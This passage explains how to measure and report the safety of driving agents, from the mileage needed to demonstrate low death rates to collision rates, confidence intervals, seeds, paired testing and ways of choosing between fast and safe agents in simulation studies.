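n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

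Waymo's 271.3 million miles by June 2026 come close to the formula's 275 million, but the formula requires a record without any deaths, and Waymo's release groups deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for city taxis because it includes freeways and country roads. In the release covering miles through March 2026, Waymo said it hadn't driven enough to report fatal crashes separately with statistical significance.

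The calculation also assumes that the driver never changes, but Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo combines them because counting each version separately would leave too few miles to measure rare crashes, and it assesses new versions through a separate safety process.

Measuring more common outcomes takes much less driving. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the requirement is only 3.9 million injury-free miles. Waymo can therefore compare injury crashes city by city, although a lower injury rate doesn't guarantee an equally large drop in deaths.

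Gigaflow could simulate 275 million miles of driving in about 61 hours at its training speed, for less than $2,300 at the published cost. But if the other cars were all cautious copies of the same policy, even a perfect record over that distance wouldn't establish the policy's death rate in traffic with human drivers.

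## How to report a comparison of two driving agents

A simulator can log every collision, kilometre and red light in every test drive, so researchers who compare agents there don't have to pick one measure. They can report collisions, other faults, distance and speed in separate rows. The return can come last, next to the terms that add up to it and the episode length.

We can fill in most of a table like this for two drivers from the highway experiment. The fast agent is the DQN agent trained for 20,000 steps, and the slow one is the language model Gemma3-12B. The measured rows come from *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*. The rows marked "illustration" assume, as before, that every crash came at decision 20 of 40 and that both cars' average position was midway across the road.

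| Measure | Fast agent | Gemma3-12B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives without a collision | 63 of 100 | 91 of 100 | Measured |
| Collisions per km | 0.40 | 0.11 | Illustration |
| Distance per drive | 0.92 km | 0.79 km | Illustration |
| Average speed | 28.3 m/s | 20.7 m/s | Measured |
| Time per km | 35 s | 48 s | From average speed |
| Lane changes per drive | 9.01 | 0 | Measured |
| Other infractions | Not reported | Not reported | |
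| Mean return (rescaled) | 29.8 | 27.4 | Illustration |
| Mean episode length | 32.6 decisions | 38.2 decisions | Illustration |
| Part of return from speed | 7.2 | 0.7 | Illustration |
| Part from lane position | 1.1 | 1.3 | Illustration |
| Part from the added constant | 21.7 | 25.5 | Illustration |
| Part from the collision penalty | −0.25 | −0.06 | Illustration |

### What each row adds

The fast agent leads by 2.4 points on return, but the top row shows that it crashed about four times as often as Gemma3-12B.

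Collisions per kilometre adjust for the extra distance the fast agent drove. This narrows the gap slightly, but the fast agent's rate is still 3.5 times Gemma3-12B's. The assumed crash time has little effect on this comparison. The fast agent's rate would be 0.45 if every crash happened at decision 10 and 0.36 if every crash happened at decision 30, while Gemma3-12B's would stay between 0.11 and 0.12.

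The distance row would show whether a car avoided collisions by parking. The highway task has no destination, but for tasks that have one, route completion belongs in this row.

Researchers should also explain how they averaged speed and travel time. The highway experiment's speed figure is the average of each drive's mean speed, so a drive that ended after five seconds counts as much as a full one. If researchers average travel time only over the drives that reached their destination, a car that crashes on all the slow, difficult routes will look quick.

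The row for other infractions is empty because the experiment counted only collisions. The researchers could have counted close calls too, since the agents received the time to collision at every decision and Gemma3-12B's instructions described any value under 2 seconds as dangerous.

In city driving, reporting route completion and collision rates separately can distinguish agents that a combined score ranks as equal. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, tested several CARLA drivers on 36 routes and listed each type of infraction per kilometre. Interfuser and TransFuser both had a driving score of 47, but TransFuser completed 93% of the distance with 2.45 vehicle collisions per kilometre, while Interfuser completed 74% with 1.14.

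Separate counts can also help researchers work out why an agent's driving changed. Fixed objects in CARLA stand outside the lanes, so a car that hits one has left its lane. When Jaeger and colleagues changed how TransFuser's network summarised the scene, these collisions fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, which suggested that the car was steering better. The driving score rose only from 39 to 43, a small change given that scores varied by 6 to 9 points between training runs.

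The bottom rows of the highway table show why the fast agent has the higher return. The constant that Highway-Env adds to every reward supplies 73% of the fast agent's return and 93% of Gemma3-12B's, so most of each return reflects how many decisions the agent survived. The fast agent earns 6.5 points more than Gemma3-12B from speed and 3.7 points less from the constant, because its episodes are shorter. The penalty for its 37 collisions lowers its average return by only a quarter of a point.

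### How many test drives?

A rate measured over 100 drives is only an estimate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show which true rates are reasonably consistent with the count:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of drives, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives an interval of zero width for an agent with no crashes, even though 100 clean drives don't prove that it can never crash.

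| Driver | Collision-free drives | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 20,000 steps | 63 of 100 | 53 to 72% |
| DQN, 50,000 steps | 89 of 100 | 81 to 94% |
| Gemma3-12B | 91 of 100 | 84 to 95% |
| DQN with Gemma3-12B's ratings, 20,000 steps | 100 of 100 | 96 to 100% |

The intervals for two drivers can overlap even when the difference between the drivers is real, so a report should also give an interval for the difference. Gemma3-12B's lead over the 89% agent is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +10. Its lead over the 63% agent is 28 points, with an interval from about 17 to 39.

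Researchers can work out the number of drives they need before testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 89% and 91% takes about 3,500 drives per agent, while detecting one between 63% and 91% takes about 32. The 100 drives in the highway experiment were therefore more than enough to find large differences but far too few to find small ones.

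A crash count of zero is also uncertain. If an agent crashes in a share q of its drives, the chance of 100 drives without a crash is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when q is 2.95%. The hybrid agent with no crashes could therefore still crash in about 3% of its drives, or roughly once every 32 km at its average speed. In general, n drives without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of up to about 3/n at the same 5% level, so ruling out a rate of one crash per 1,000 drives takes about 3,000 crash-free drives. The same calculation gives the mileage needed to support claims about deaths on real roads.

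### Giving both drivers the same traffic

When traffic is random, an agent can look worse because it was given harder scenes. Paired testing removes this source of luck by giving both agents the same scenes and comparing their results scene by scene. The highway experiment gave every agent the same 100 numbered starts but did not compare results scene by scene. Because the traffic reacted to each agent, paired runs began with the same scene but could then unfold differently.

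For a yes-or-no outcome such as a crash, only the scenes where the two agents' outcomes differ help to tell them apart. The 89% agent crashed in 11 scenes and Gemma3-12B in 9. If the 89% agent also crashed in all 9 of Gemma3-12B's crash scenes, the outcomes differ in only 2 scenes, both in Gemma3-12B's favour. That is weak evidence, because two coin tosses land the same way half the time. If the agents never crashed in the same scene, the outcomes differ in 20 scenes, but the 11 to 9 split is no stronger evidence.

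Pairing drives by scene helps most when the same scenes are hard for both agents. If the other agent also crashed in every scene where Gemma3-12B crashed, about 390 shared scenes would be enough to detect a 2-point gap, instead of 3,500 drives per agent. If their crashes are unrelated, pairing does almost nothing to reduce the number of drives needed. The published totals don't show which case applies, so researchers should release the outcome of every drive along with its scene number.

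*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that using one random seed for the whole program can break the pairing without anyone noticing. A seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random numbers. If two agents have networks of different sizes, setting up the larger one uses more random numbers. The program then places the traffic using a different part of the sequence for each agent, so the agents get different scenes. Using separate seeds for the agent and the simulator prevents this.

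### One trained agent, or a way of training agents?

More test drives measure one trained agent more precisely, but they can't show how well its training method would do if researchers ran it again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote" and lists several things that change from run to run, including the network's random starting values, the agent's exploration and small inconsistencies in graphics-card arithmetic.

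The highway experiment trained each DQN agent with one seed, so it is weak evidence that training for 50,000 steps generally produces safer drivers than training for 20,000.

An invented example shows how much the seed can matter. Suppose a team trains five agents with different seeds and tests each on 100 drives. The collision-free rates are 60%, 74%, 85%, 89% and 92%, with a mean of 80%. If the team treats these as 500 drives by one driver, the 95% interval runs from 76 to 83%. But the team has only five independent results from its training method. With a standard deviation of 13.1 points, the interval for the method's mean is

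80 ± 2.776 × 13.1 / √5

or about 64 to 96%. The multiplier 2.776 comes from Student's t-distribution for five results, and it assumes that results across seeds follow roughly a bell curve. Driving more test scenes with the same five agents would hardly narrow the interval.

Bootstrapping avoids the bell-curve assumption. A program draws a new set of runs from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the new set's mean. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of those means is the interval. For a claim about a training method, the program should draw whole training runs instead of single drives. With very few runs, though, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

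The number of runs needed depends on how often training fails badly. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes DQN on a simple navigation task where about 5% of runs produced very poor agents. A researcher who trained ten agents would have a 60% chance of seeing none of these failures, and would then overestimate average performance and underestimate its variation. The paper concludes that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 may not be enough.

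Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found the same problem in research on Atari games, where 3 to 10 runs are common. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games and concluded that one published ranking of two algorithms was probably the wrong way round. They also rejected having everyone use the same fixed seeds, because this wouldn't show how an algorithm does with other seeds and might favour some algorithms.

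Driving papers face the same computing limits. For most comparisons, Jaeger and colleagues trained three agents of each kind, tested each agent three times, and reported the standard deviation between training runs. One comparison changed how the car received its route. Agents that followed commands such as "turn right" had a driving score of 32 ± 8, and agents that received the coordinates of points along the route scored 39 ± 9. With three runs each, that gap could easily be chance. Route completion rose from 56 ± 12 to 84 ± 7, which is much harder to attribute to chance, so reporting it separately gave clearer evidence of a difference than the combined score did.

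Zimmerlin and colleagues, whose identical cars got different leaderboard scores, also call for standard tests with several seeds before anyone draws strong conclusions.

### Why trimmed averages can hide crashes

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for getting steadier results from a handful of runs. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the middle half. They designed it for sets of many tasks, where a huge score on one task can dominate an ordinary average.

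For safety, the lowest results are often the ones that matter. Suppose a training method produces 20 drivers, of which 16 finish 98% of their drives without a collision and 4 finish only 50%. The ordinary mean is 88.4%. The interquartile mean is 98%, because it discards the five lowest results, including all four dangerous drivers. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of DQN agents that learned to jump off a cliff in every episode, and objects that removing them from the average hides a real fault in the algorithm.

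Trimming individual drives would be worse, because an agent could then crash in a quarter of them without affecting its score. In the highway illustration, trimming would remove all nine of Gemma3-12B's crashes and 25 of the fast agent's 37. The fast agent's lead in episode return would grow from 2.4 points to 3.5.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which keeps the bad runs visible. Crash counts should include every run and every drive. Anyone who plans to use a training method should also look at the worst driver it produced. With 29 independent runs, researchers can be 95% confident that at least 90% of the drivers the method produces would match or beat the worst of the 29.

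### Three ways to choose a winner

One way to choose between agents when their results are reported as separate measures is to set a safety threshold first and compare speed only among the agents that meet it. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei rank every agent that breaks a safety limit below every agent that keeps it. They argue that there is usually a level of unsafe behavior below which further reductions bring no useful benefit.

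Suppose the threshold is 90% of drives without a collision, which is far too low for a real road but suits these agents. Gemma3-12B passes with 91% and the fast agent fails, so Gemma3-12B wins. But its interval extends down to 84%, so we can't be confident that it meets the threshold. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to be above 90%, which neither agent achieves because it takes at least 96 drives out of 100 without a collision.

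Used alone, the threshold can give too much weight to a narrow win on speed, as with the cost limits in MetaDrive. Ray and colleagues avoid this by ranking one agent above another within the limit only if it is better on either return or safety and at least as good on the other. They measure safety throughout training because they want agents to avoid harm while learning. For agents that have finished training, a report can use collisions in test drives instead.

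That idea leads to a second method, which is to plot every agent by safety and speed and keep those that no other agent beats on both. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* tested 16 agents on the highway task and includes such a plot for all its tasks, but doesn't mark the unbeaten agents. Twelve of the 16 were DQN agents trained partly on a language model's ratings, which the researchers added to the reward, averaged with it, or centred around zero before adding. Applying the method to all 16 leaves seven agents.

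| Driver | Collision-free rate | Speed score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN alone, 20,000 steps | 63% | 0.83 |
| DQN with Qwen3-14B's ratings averaged in, 20,000 steps | 73% | 0.77 |
| DQN with Qwen3-14B's ratings centred, 50,000 steps | 80% | 0.70 |
| DQN alone, 50,000 steps | 89% | 0.68 |
| DQN with Qwen3-14B's ratings added, 20,000 steps | 92% | 0.57 |
| DQN with Qwen3-14B's ratings centred, 20,000 steps | 96% | 0.50 |
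| DQN with Gemma3-12B's ratings averaged in, 20,000 steps | 100% | 0.35 |

Gemma3-12B driving on its own isn't on the list, because eight of the hybrids were both faster and safer. Someone who cares a lot about safety would choose it over the fast agent if those were the only two choices, but with all 16 drivers available, nobody judging only by speed and safety would choose it, however much they care about crashes.

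Chance affects who makes the list, since several neighbouring drivers differ by only a few crashes. Comparing many drivers also produces false alarms. If 15 drivers were all as safe as a reference driver, and each comparison had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference, at least one comparison would do so about 54% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.33%. Meeting the stricter threshold takes more drives, so it helps to compare fewer agents.

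The third method is a weighted sum with the price of a crash stated openly. One version converts everything into seconds per kilometre:

total = travel time per km + price of a crash × collisions per km

Per kilometre, the fast agent saves 13 seconds and has about 0.29 more collisions. It is therefore better only if a crash counts for less than about 45 seconds of travel time. That limit would be 39 seconds if crashes happened at decision 10, and 52 seconds if they happened at decision 30. For someone who values an hour at $20, 45 seconds is worth 25 cents.

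| Price of one crash | Fast agent's total per km | Gemma3-12B's total per km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 39 s | 49 s |
| 45 seconds | 53 s | 53 s |
| 1 hour | 1,479 s | 458 s |

This is still a single score, like the return, but readers can see how many seconds a crash counts for and substitute their own number. Publishing the number at which the agents' ranking changes is more useful than publishing one total, because most readers can judge at once whether avoiding a crash is worth more than 45 seconds.

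### The case for one number

A single score lets a leaderboard rank its entries and makes progress easy to follow, as it did when scores rose on CARLA's first leaderboard. It also provides a way to choose among the many checkpoints, or saved copies of the network, that training produces. Software that automatically tunes settings such as the learning rate usually needs a single number to compare the hundreds of combinations it tries.

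A long table lets authors emphasise whichever row favours their agent. A score that everyone agreed on beforehand makes this harder.

These are good reasons to use one number for a particular job, but that number needn't be the return, or the only result in the paper. Researchers can name their main measure and ranking rule before testing and still publish every result. A leaderboard can sort by one column and show the others. The rising CARLA scores also didn't show why the cars were improving. Jaeger and colleagues found that leading systems had learned to steer straight towards the next point on the route. This helped them recover from small errors but made them cut corners when the point was far away.

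A tuning program can also use the threshold rule, for example by rejecting any setting with too many collisions, then choosing the fastest of the rest. Ray and colleagues point out that with a single reward, designers can't tell in advance which crash penalty will produce the safety level they want. They have to guess a penalty, train an agent and measure how safe it is.

Whichever metric researchers use to choose an agent, the chosen agent needs a fresh test. If 20 checkpoints each have an 89% chance of finishing a drive without a collision, and researchers test each on a separate set of 100 drives, the highest score will be about 94% on average by luck alone. Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of inflation in published Atari results, where reporting the best score during training instead of the final one changed scores by more than the real gap between algorithms.

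*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* questions whether researchers should rank algorithms at all. It argues that a few simulated tasks can almost never show that one algorithm is better in general, and that experiments explaining why an algorithm fails are more useful. That is a fair objection to many research papers, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose which of two driving agents to put in a car.

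### Where the return still belongs

Researchers should still plot the return on learning curves, but against the number of simulator steps instead of episodes. An agent that always crashes after 10 steps gets 5,000 steps of practice in 500 episodes, while one that always lasts 40 steps gets 20,000. Plotted by episode, the second agent may seem to learn faster only because it has had four times as much practice.

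The return is most useful for debugging when it is reported alongside the crash rate. If both rise, as they did late in training in HighJax, the algorithm is working and the reward function needs attention. If the return stays flat, the problem is more likely in the algorithm, its settings or the information the agent receives.

Researchers can use the return to compare two algorithms that maximise the same reward. They then have to report the full reward formula, including any constant or shaping, the time step, the events that end an episode and the time limit. They should put similar effort into tuning both algorithms. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* adds that if an algorithm uses discounting only to help learning, its test score should be the undiscounted return.

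The time limit needs particular care. The same paper's tests included Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Cutting episodes off after 200 steps instead of 10,000 made one algorithm look better and more consistent, because the shorter limit reduced how much reward stuck agents could lose.
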